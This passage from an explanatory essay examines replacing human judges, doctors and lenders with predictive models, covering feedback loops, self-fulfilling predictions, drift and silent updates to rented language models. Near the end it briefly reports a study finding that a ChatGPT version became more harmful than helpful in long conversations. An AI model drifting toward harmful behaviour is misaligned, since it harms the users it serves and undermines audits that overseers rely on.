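A patient's later outcome can be a better training label than anyone's opinion of the image. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic ran a model on old abdominal scans of people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. It detected the disease an average of 475 days before clinicians had, according to Reason magazine's *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026). A model trained to match the original readings would have learned to miss those cancers. But because everyone in the group had cancer, the results cannot show how many healthy people the model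 would wrongly flag, which matters a great deal for a rare disease.

### One reader instead of two

The strongest evidence from live patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. For half of the women, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

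The AI therefore replaced one of the two readers in most cases, but a radiologist still read every mammogram and decided which women to call back. The radiologists also saw the AI's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, so the trial tested replacement and advice together.

Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were *interval cancers*, diagnosed between screenings. They were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

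The published percentages imply that, for every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, screening with AI found about 21 more cancers but prevented only about 3 interval cancers (those found after screening). The ordinary group had 74 cancers found at screening and 26 interval cancers, while the AI group had about 95 and 23.

Many of the other 18 may be cancers that the next screening would have found, and finding them sooner may save lives. Some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The detection rate counts both kinds as successes, so it is a proxy for what patients care about, avoiding serious illness and death. The trial is good evidence that AI can take over most second readings without making screening worse. It does not show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk mammograms.

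### Language models against physicians

A language model can read a whole case and propose a diagnosis, a broader task than an image model's. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a team led by researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School compared physicians with a preview version of o1, an OpenAI language model from 2024. *Reason* reports the main results.

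| Test | o1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among those listed, case studies | 78% | about 30% |
| Average score for next steps, five clinical vignettes | 89% | 34% |
| Exact or very close diagnosis at triage, emergency cases | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

These differences are large. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so the table probably understates what a current model could do with the same material. The gap is smallest in the emergency cases, which are closest to everyday work, possibly because case studies tend to feature unusual illnesses, where wide knowledge of the medical literature helps most. But the tests used different scoring, so the gaps are not strictly comparable.

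All three tests used written cases. Somebody else had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to write down, which is often a large part of the diagnosis. The physicians could not notice that a patient looked grey or was evasive about drinking, so, like Goldberg's psychologists, they had no information that the model lacked. The tests are therefore strong evidence that the model reasons better from a given set of facts, but much weaker evidence that it would do better on a ward.

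Using live patients could change the result in either direction. A physician would regain the private information, but a language model that talked to patients could also ask questions, and might ask more than a hurried doctor. The AI interviewer in the Philippine hiring experiment got more relevant answers from job applicants than human recruiters did, though that finding may not carry over to patients in pain.

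Physicians graded the answers to the vignettes and the emergency cases, and in the emergency test they did not know which answers came from o1. Blind grading prevents favouritism, but it measures agreement with physicians, not whether patients recovered. A correct diagnosis at triage helps only if it changes the treatment, and many emergency patients would get the right diagnosis an hour later anyway. Harvard's announcement described the results as good enough to justify clinical testing. A clinical trial would need to count complications, return visits and deaths as well as correct diagnoses.

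## Feedback loops: decisions that shape the next training data

Most of the models in the earlier comparisons learned from cases that people had decided. Once a model replaces those people, its own decisions determine which outcomes enter the records, and its developer later retrains it on those records. This *feedback loop* can turn an accident in the first batch of data into an entrenched error.

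### Seven loans out of ten

Suppose two groups of borrowers both repay 90 percent of the time. A lender makes ten trial loans to each and then lends only to groups that have repaid at least 80 percent of their loans. The first group repays nine of its ten loans. The second has bad luck and repays seven. The lender's model estimates the second group's repayment rate at 70 percent, so the lender refuses everyone in that group. With no new loans to that group, the estimate stays at 70 percent however often the lender retrains the model.

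A group that repays 90 percent of the time has about a 7 percent chance of repaying seven or fewer of its first ten loans, so a lender that tried out 100 such groups could expect to shut out about seven of them by bad luck.

Good luck has no such lasting effect. Suppose a third group repays only 70 percent of its loans but happens to repay nine of the first ten.

| | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|
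| True repayment rate | 90% | 70% |
| Repaid out of the first 10 loans | 7 | 9 |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Lend |
| Repaid out of 20 more loans, on average | 18, if the lender made them | 14 |
| Estimate after all 30 loans | 83%, if the lender made them | 77% |

Twenty more loans would typically correct either mistake, but only the third group gets them, because the lender stops lending to groups it refuses. The trial loans gave repayment estimates that were right on average. After the lender acts on them, defaults on new loans correct most of the overestimates, but the underestimates remain, so chance errors leave the estimates biased downward.

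In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) use *censoring* to describe a system that refuses people with certain features in every round and so never observes their outcomes. In one of their simulations, a group made up 15 percent of the population, but the first training data included none of its members who had repaid. Every later model refused the whole group. On the data it had collected, the system had an AUC of 0.811, compared with 0.795 for a system that started with representative data. On an unbiased sample of the whole population, the figures were 0.660 and 0.756, so a lender that trusted its own records would have preferred the worse system. A one-time change to the approval rule in the first round had a similar effect.

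Refusal can also change the applicant. People whom lenders refuse because they have no credit history cannot build one, and Chien and colleagues estimate that about 26 million Americans are in this position.

The trap is weaker when a model uses many facts about each applicant, because some members of the second group will qualify on income or savings, and their repayments can raise the estimate for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) reports simulations in which a steady flow of new applicants by itself added some variety to the people approved, but strategies that deliberately tried lending to applicants whose repayment was uncertain did better.

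### Five loan officers or one model

When people disagree, their decisions continue to produce some data about cases that others would reject. For example, a lenient bail judge releases defendants whom a stricter colleague would detain. Suppose five loan officers each make ten loans to the second group and rely only on their own experience. Each has a 7 percent chance of deciding to stop lending to the group, but the chance that all five do is less than one in 500,000.

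A model that pools the same fifty loans has about a 1 percent chance of estimating a repayment rate below 80 percent, so it is less likely to make this error than any one officer. But if it does, nobody at the lender makes another loan to the group, so the lender never gets the repayment data that could correct the estimate.

Inconsistency helps in the same way. Noise counted against judges in the error formula, but it also leads a loan officer to approve someone on Tuesday whom they would have refused on Monday, and the lender learns how that loan turns out. A fixed model with a fixed cut-off would refuse the same application on both days, so the lender would not get that information.

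A bank that wrongly refuses to lend to a group may not discover its mistake even when a competitor lends to that group. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) describes a mainstream bank that knows a minority group's average return but overestimates how much the returns vary. Suppose returns follow a bell curve with an average of $500 per loan, and the bank accepts at most a 5 percent chance of losing more than $1,000. If it thinks the standard deviation is $1,000, it puts that chance at 6.7 percent and refuses. If the standard deviation is really $800, the chance is only 3 percent and the bank should lend. A subprime lender, whose higher rates let it tolerate more risk, serves the group and sees the repayments. The mainstream bank doesn't see them, so it keeps refusing, and the group's members keep paying more than they need to.

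People who decide alone also learn little from the cases they refuse, like the bail judge who never releases anyone with an out-of-state address. In medicine, *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses doctors who withdraw life support because they expect a coma patient to do badly. The patient dies whether or not the prognosis was correct, so the doctors learn nothing about their accuracy from the death. Replacing people with a model therefore loses the most evidence where they used to disagree, and little where a whole profession shares such a belief, because its members were producing little evidence.

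### Records that follow attention

A loan can show a lender that its estimate was too high or too low, but a police patrol produces more one-sided evidence if the police keep only a count of crimes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a force with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen by a lottery weighted by the number of crimes on record there. A visit may add a crime to that area's record, but finding none leaves the record unchanged.

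If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the starting records. With one recorded crime in each area at the start, every split is equally likely, so half the time one area ends up with at least three quarters of the patrols. If the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second area's share of patrols approaches 100 percent, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would give it 52 percent. Here the overestimate persists because sending more patrols to an area produces more crime records there, which seem to justify the patrols.

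Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the officer goes, so including them in the data weakens the feedback loop. Suppose the crime rates in the two areas are 10 and 20 percent, which would justify giving the second area 67 percent of patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 91 percent if officers' discoveries have nine tenths of the weight in the data, and 73 percent if discoveries and reports have equal weight. This assumes that residents are equally likely to report crime in both areas. Counting crimes per visit would remove much of the remaining distortion, as long as the officer keeps visiting both areas.

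These results describe a simplified police force rather than a real one. The closest evidence Ensign and colleagues cite is another simulation, in which the commercial system PredPol repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods when run on drug-crime data from Oakland.

### Predictions that come true, and predictions that prevent themselves

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome as well as the record of it. The prediction is *self-fulfilling* if acting on it makes it come true and *self-defeating* if acting on it prevents the predicted outcome.

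Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example from cancer care in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A medical centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare patients the side effects, it now uses a model to limit the treatment to those with the longest predicted survival, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who would benefit most.

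The invented figures below compare this policy with a helpful one, in which doctors start giving a drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. Each policy affects one of two groups of equal size.

| | Withdrawing radiotherapy | Starting the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome that the model predicts | Surviving six months | Heart attack |
| Rate in the affected group | Falls from 40% to 20% | Falls from 30% to 15% |
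| Rate in the other group | 60% | 10% |
| Model's AUC | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 | Falls from 0.66 to 0.56 |

The harmful policy raises the model's AUC because it widens the gap between the groups, while the helpful policy lowers the AUC by narrowing that gap. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might drop the helpful one.

Calibration is no safer as a guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment in this setting only if using it made no difference to outcomes, either because each group's treatment stayed the same or because it changed only where the treatment has no effect.

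Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies a form of life support to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10 percent. The model predicts a 9 percent chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. They go without the treatment and die, and after retraining on their deaths, the model predicts 0 percent for the next such patients. The technology may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital has no way of noticing.

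Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, they recorded a death, as if doctors had switched the patient to palliative care. With repeated retraining, the false positive rate rose from 20 percent while the AUC stayed about the same. A model that was never updated did better than one retrained on the distorted records, although without the loop it would have done much worse than the retrained model. The simulation is a worst case because every false alarm became a recorded death. When the simulated doctors followed the model only part of the time, the damage generally grew more slowly.

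### Successful treatment that makes the sick look safe

Self-defeating predictions mislead retraining in the opposite direction. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of influenza. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, so few people fall ill, and a new estimate based on that year's records makes vaccination look unnecessary.

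Suppose 30 percent of patients with a certain pattern of test results die under usual care. Doctors who see a risk score treat these patients more intensively, and each point of the score lowers the death rate by half a point. A model that a hospital retrains every year on the latest outcomes then follows the rule

next score = 30 − ½ × current score

The scores run 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, and settle at 20. Retraining has then made the score accurate again, since 20 percent of the patients die when doctors respond to a score of 20. But if the hospital had kept the original score of 30, only 15 percent would have died.

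If each point of the score lowered the death rate by a full point, the scores would alternate between 30 and 0 forever, and patients would be safe one year and neglected the next. Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can arise whenever higher scores lead to more intervention. Unlike the lender's wrong refusals, these underestimates become visible, because deaths rise again when doctors relax.

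Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, tested the effect in simulations using data from 130,000 patients. In one, acting on a model's warnings prevented just 5 percent of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of deaths, the model correctly left 27 percent of survivors unflagged, down from 44 percent. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Successful treatment may not explain the whole decline, because the simulation also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly called safe would die of neglect.

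The damage can spread to models for other outcomes. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some later deaths, so a hospital that successfully uses a model to predict kidney injury will have distorted records when it develops a mortality model. In a second simulation by Vaid and colleagues, this made the new mortality model less accurate, though the effect on its AUC was small.

### When repeated retraining settles

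Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes, which they call *performative*. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise when people act on that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the size of its error on a case Z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

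PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z from D(θ)

Retraining solves a different problem. It finds the best model for the data that the previous model brought about:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, and *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Suppose a bank charges riskier borrowers more, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Say the actual default rate is 8 percent plus a fifth of the predicted rate. If the bank starts by predicting 8 percent, retraining raises the prediction to 9.6 percent, then 9.92, until it settles at 10. That final prediction is correct, but the higher payments cause 2 of the 10 percentage points.

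Retraining settles here because the outcome responds only weakly to the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it always settles, and at a single stable point, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50 percent, treatment always works, and everyone left untreated dies. A model retrained each year will predict certain death one year and certain survival the next.

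The lending example breaks the condition in another way. If the lender makes no loans to the second group, the loss is the same whatever it estimates for that group, so γ is zero. The lender can then settle near 90 percent, where it lends, or at 70 percent, where it refuses, and the first ten loans determine which.

A stable point can still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when feedback is weak and the loss also changes only gradually with the data, every stable model is close to every optimal model. But "optimal" here refers only to prediction error. In the bank example, predicting 0 percent gives a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.090 at the stable point, because it leads to cheaper loans and therefore fewer defaults. In this case, the lower-error prediction also benefits borrowers. In intensive care, however, a model that predicted death for every patient, and so led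 doctors to withdraw life support from all of them, could have a performative risk of zero.

The theory also compares models only with one another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the theory has no term for outcomes when nobody deploys a model. An institution deciding whether to replace its judges needs to compare a model with that baseline.

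### Approving some people at random

A lender can escape the trap by approving a few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose 400 people from the second group apply each year and the lender approves 5 percent of them by lottery. The resulting 20 loans have an 87 percent chance of raising the group's estimated repayment rate to 80 percent or more. Assume that each loan is $5,000, that funding costs and recoveries are the same as in the earlier break-even formula, and that the interest rate breaks even when 80 percent of borrowers repay. If the group's true repayment rate is only 70 percent, the lender loses about $5,600 on the 20 loans. If it is 90 percent, the lender earns about $112,500 a year by lending to all 400 applicants.

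The lottery matters because an officer who picked the 20 most promising applicants would learn little about the other 380. With a lottery, the missing outcomes are missing at random. The uncertainty bonus in the hiring study targets exploration more closely, but it doesn't give every applicant a known chance of being chosen.

In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection with a million borrowers in each run, choosing 8 percent of actions at random lowered the existing policy's score by about half a percent. The score is not the same as cash, and the study did not measure the effect on full settlements. Random choices would also do much more harm where a single bad outcome is very serious, as in a bail court.

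Chien and colleagues point out that the lottery can also harm the people it selects, because someone who gets a loan by chance and cannot repay it ends up with a worse credit record. They suggest combining random approvals with *recourse*, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to get a loan. Recourse adds useful new cases to the data if the change makes people more likely to repay, but only rewards gaming if it doesn't. Bouyamourn and Tolbert instead propose that a third party cover part of the mainstream bank's possible losses. In their model, this guarantee can be small and temporary because the bank keeps lending once it has seen enough repayments.

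Random decisions are harder to defend in a hospital. Adam and colleagues expect that clinicians would reject them because two similar patients could get different predictions.

### Held-out patients and records of treatment

A hospital can instead keep a *hold-out set* of patients whose doctors never see the score. These patients receive usual care, so the model doesn't influence their outcomes. In the earlier example, they would show the 30 percent death rate that retraining had obscured. With 100 such patients, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, and 15 more of them would die than if their doctors had seen the original score. That would be very hard to justify once the hospital knew that the score saved lives. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) offers two algorithms for choosing the size of the set, but acknowledges that the approach still needs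 simplifying assumptions, such as no changes other than those the model causes.

A hospital system can withhold a score from randomly chosen teams or sites while it is still unknown whether the score helps. Van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's teams both recommend such *cluster-randomised trials*, which compare patient outcomes rather than the model's apparent accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

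Recording interventions is easier and seems worth doing everywhere, but it only partly corrects the problem. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the retrained model a marker for patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and also tried dropping those patients. Both methods helped somewhat, but neither restored the share of survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged. Dropping patients also recreates the selective-labels problem, because the dropped patients are those with the highest predicted risk. Adam and colleagues had more success with the opposite kind of loop. Leaving out every patient whose death the model had predicted worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which a real hospital could not identify.

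With a fuller record, a model can instead estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where the data are good enough. Without a randomised trial, it requires the hospital to have recorded every important reason why doctors treated one patient and not another, so the doctors' private information is again a problem.

A hospital also has to start recording before it deploys the model. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that once a model is part of the decision process, no one can use the collected labels to separate the model's errors from the clinicians'.

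## Drift: a fixed model in a changing world

A fixed model can also become less accurate because of changes it did not cause. Hospitals buy new equipment, legislatures rewrite bail laws and new diseases appear, while the model keeps the weights it learned from older cases. *Drift* is a change after deployment, in the cases or in how facts relate to outcomes, that reduces a fixed model's accuracy.

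### Three kinds of change

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a dataset shift as a change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which is how often each combination of recorded facts X and outcome Y occurs.

The mix of cases, P(X), can change. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that takes over rural practices. If the same facts imply the same risk for the new patients, a model that was right about P(Y | X) stays right, although a different number of patients will cross the threshold. In practice, the model may do badly on kinds of patients that were rare in its training data.

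The base rate, P(Y), can change too. Suppose 80 percent of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 10 percent of other patients. In January, when 20 percent of patients have flu, someone with a fever has a 67 percent chance of having it. In June, when 2 percent have flu, the chance is 14 percent. This also changes P(Y | X), but the odds of flu fall by the same factor for everyone, so a developer who knows the new base rate can correct every prediction.

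No such shortcut exists when P(Y | X) changes, so that the same facts now imply a different probability of the outcome. When Covid-19 arrived, fever became a weaker sign of bacterial infection, because many feverish patients had the new virus. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that the causes of such shifts occur together more often than not.

### Right order, wrong probabilities

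Suppose a court detains every defendant whose predicted risk of missing a hearing is above 20 percent. It then starts sending text reminders, which halve every defendant's risk.

| Predicted risk | Defendants | True risk before reminders | True risk after reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 200 | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 100 | 50% | 25% |

The model still ranks the groups correctly, and its AUC falls only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. But its average prediction is now twice the true rate. The court still detains the 200 people in the third row, even though their true risk has fallen below its threshold for detention. If released, 170 of them would have appeared in court.

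Models tested on national surveys show the same pattern. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later surveys. By 2024 the AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but actual cases per 100 predicted had fallen from 101 to 79. The error does not always grow steadily. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, a score fixed in 2015 had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.86 in every later survey, but actual cases per 100 predicted were 83 in 2017, 102 in 2021 and 90 in 2023.

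How hard drift is to repair depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls it *level drift* when average risk changes but the relative weights of the facts stay right, so resetting the baseline is enough. In *structural drift*, the weights themselves change and the model needs refitting. In the paper's data from Silesian intensive-care units, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between eras, but the model as a whole showed only level drift because the changes partly cancelled out.

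### The sepsis model

Drift mostly does not explain the best-known disappointment among hospital models, a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells health-records software. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

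| | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC reported by the developer | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| AUC at the hospital | 0.63 |
| Hospitalisations with an alert | 18% |
| Sepsis cases missed | 67% |
| Chance of sepsis after an alert | 12% |

Staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every alert, they would have had to examine 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic replied that the hospital had set a low threshold, and pointed to a smaller study that associated the system with fewer deaths.

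The two sets of AUCs differed largely because of how sepsis was labelled. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the developer identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of 77,000 patients, which also found that the model looked accurate when its predictions came after tests or treatment had begun, when clinicians already suspected the illness.

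Drift appeared in sepsis alerts when the Covid-19 pandemic began. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 percent three weeks before that case to 21 percent three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43 percent although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

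Finlayson and colleagues attribute the increase in alerts to a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. But hospitals had also cancelled routine operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. Cancelling operations can raise the share of patients with alerts but not the number of alerts, so the increase must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and we can't tell from alert counts alone how much each contributed.

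Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Still, only one in every 21 to 35 alerts was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could make many more mistakes than it expected.

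That test began right after each system had tuned the model, so it provides little evidence about decay. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version for five and a half months without showing clinicians the scores, and detected no drift. But the choice of label made a large difference, with an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which standard definition of sepsis they used.

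### Four hospital models over two years

A longer study did find decay. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table includes the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

| What the model predicts | AUC before deployment | AUC after month 6 | Slope before deployment | Slope after month 6 |
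|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened first. In the first six months, the AUC of the first three models fell by only 0.01, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.09 to 0.13. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the drift late. The scan model differed in that its ranking worsened more.

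Changes in the patients explained little of the decline. Calibration was worse in periods when more inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late. This suggests that a model can perform worse because nurses fill in a form at a different time of day, though an association within one organisation doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline.

Recalibration solves only part of the problem. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models that predicted patients' outcomes after surgery from 2014 to 2023, and recalibrated each one whenever monitoring detected a problem. The models needed two, four and six updates. The readmission model regained both calibration and accuracy, but the death and pneumonia models stayed calibrated without regaining their accuracy.

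It is unclear how common such decay is. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found decay in 91 percent of 128 model-dataset pairs, but warns against reading this figure as the share of medical tools that will fail.

### A new bail law

A change in the law can make a comparison between judges and a model out of date even if neither gets worse. The New York bail studies used cases from 2008 to 2013. A 2019 state reform ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, point out that the reform significantly changed when judges can set bail, and leave open whether their results still hold.

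Suppose a model made 4 fewer mistakes per 100 cases than judges did on lesser charges, which made up 70 percent of the old cases, and 1 more per 100 on serious charges, which made up the rest. Overall, the model made 2.5 fewer mistakes per 100 cases. If a new law then requires release for all lesser charges, judges decide only the serious cases, and replacing them with the model would add 1 mistake per 100 cases.

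The relation between facts and outcomes may have changed too. Some defendants who once had cash at stake now have none, which could make them more likely to miss court. Others now keep a job or home they would have lost after a few weeks in jail, which could have the opposite effect. Only outcomes recorded under the new law can show which effect is larger.

### Applicants who learn the rule

People can also change the recorded facts on purpose. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least $1,000 in savings. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 have the savings. Five percent of those 500 would default, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Then 200 people without the savings learn of the rule and each borrow $1,000 from a relative for a day.

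Nobody has become more or less likely to repay, and the default rate among all applicants is still 10 percent. But 700 people now show savings, and 7.9 percent of them would default. If the lender retrains its model and refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 6 percent, it will refuse all 700, including the 500 who really saved.

Institutions also adapt. Finlayson and colleagues note that hospitals recorded more sepsis when payment for it differed from payment for other causes of death. A model trained on such records, as the first sepsis model was, could become miscalibrated even if patients' health did not change.

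Applicants can learn a loan officer's habits too, but that helps only with that officer, whereas a trick that works on a model works at every branch. An officer might also ask why money was deposited the day before the application. A lender can slow adaptation by keeping its rule secret, but then honest applicants can't find out what would improve their chances.

### Language models that change under the same name

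An institution that rents a language model has a different problem, because the model can change while the cases stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from *product drift*, in which it offers a different model under the same name. After either kind of drift, an earlier audit no longer describes the system in use, and the institution can't tell from the audit alone that it is out of date.

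*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence of drift. A comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023 found large changes on several tasks. A more recent study tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents. An effect that was strong in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June, although the protocol and the dated model name were the same. The researchers conclude that the provider silently updated the model. That is plausible, but a fault elsewhere in the set-up could also explain exact zeros in every run.

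Users have little means of checking whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in the provider's safety report. One DeepSeek model name covered ten successive releases in 19 months. Even if the model stays the same, a provider can change the hidden instructions or safety filters used with it.

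The technology to detect or prevent unannounced model updates already exists. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents, so a user can confirm that nothing has changed. An institution can also run an openly available model on its own computers. This prevents unannounced updates, but the model then stays the same while the world changes.

### Who notices

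At Michigan, nurses noticed the excess alerts because they interrupted their work, and the hospital paused the alerts within about four weeks of its first Covid-19 patient. The model had no way to detect the problem. If it had instead begun to miss more cases, nurses would have had no sign of the error until patients became visibly ill.

People also notice sudden changes more easily than gradual ones. Suppose a judge releases 20 defendants of a kind that used to have a 30 percent risk of missing court, and 3 of them miss it. The risk may have halved, but if it is still 30 percent, there is an 11 percent chance that 3 or fewer would miss court. Judges can also overreact, like those in the mid-Atlantic city who detained more low-risk people after hearing of one violent crime.

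A court that monitors its model can pool cases that no single judge would see together. In the example with reminders, the court released 700 people and the model predicted that 100 would miss court. Only 50 did, which is far too few to be chance. Comparing those numbers would reveal the error sooner than judges could notice it, and without that check the court might never discover it. Monitoring is more important when a model replaces judges, because replacement removes the people who might have noticed such errors. Judges who stay and use a model's advice can also become less vigilant. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who became worse at detecting disease because they relied too much on software.

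The check works only where the court sees outcomes. If the reminders had helped only people with a predicted risk of 30 percent or more, everyone whose risk had fallen would be in jail. The released defendants' records would look the same as before, and the error would be entrenched.

Lenders also have to wait for outcomes. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans a month, and the default rate on new loans rises from 10 to 13 percent in January. The lender needs about 400 finished loans to have even a one-in-two chance of telling the rise from bad luck. The last of those loans ends 16 months after the change, and by then the lender has made 1,600 loans at the wrong price. It could look at missed early payments instead, but those are a proxy for defaults, and they misled the British lender whose examiners earned bonuses for avoiding them.

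In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes arrived after one to three days for the intensive-care model and two to eight weeks for the outpatient one. Missing and late inputs were visible immediately, and tended to increase before or while the models lost calibration. They are a useful early warning, but they would not reveal a change in what a fever indicates about a patient.

When outcomes do arrive, treatment that the model prompted may have changed them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes a correction that worked well in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how much the treatment helps.

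Only about 9 percent of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for monitoring after deployment, according to a study cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*. Hospitals can also be slow to act on a known problem. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model.

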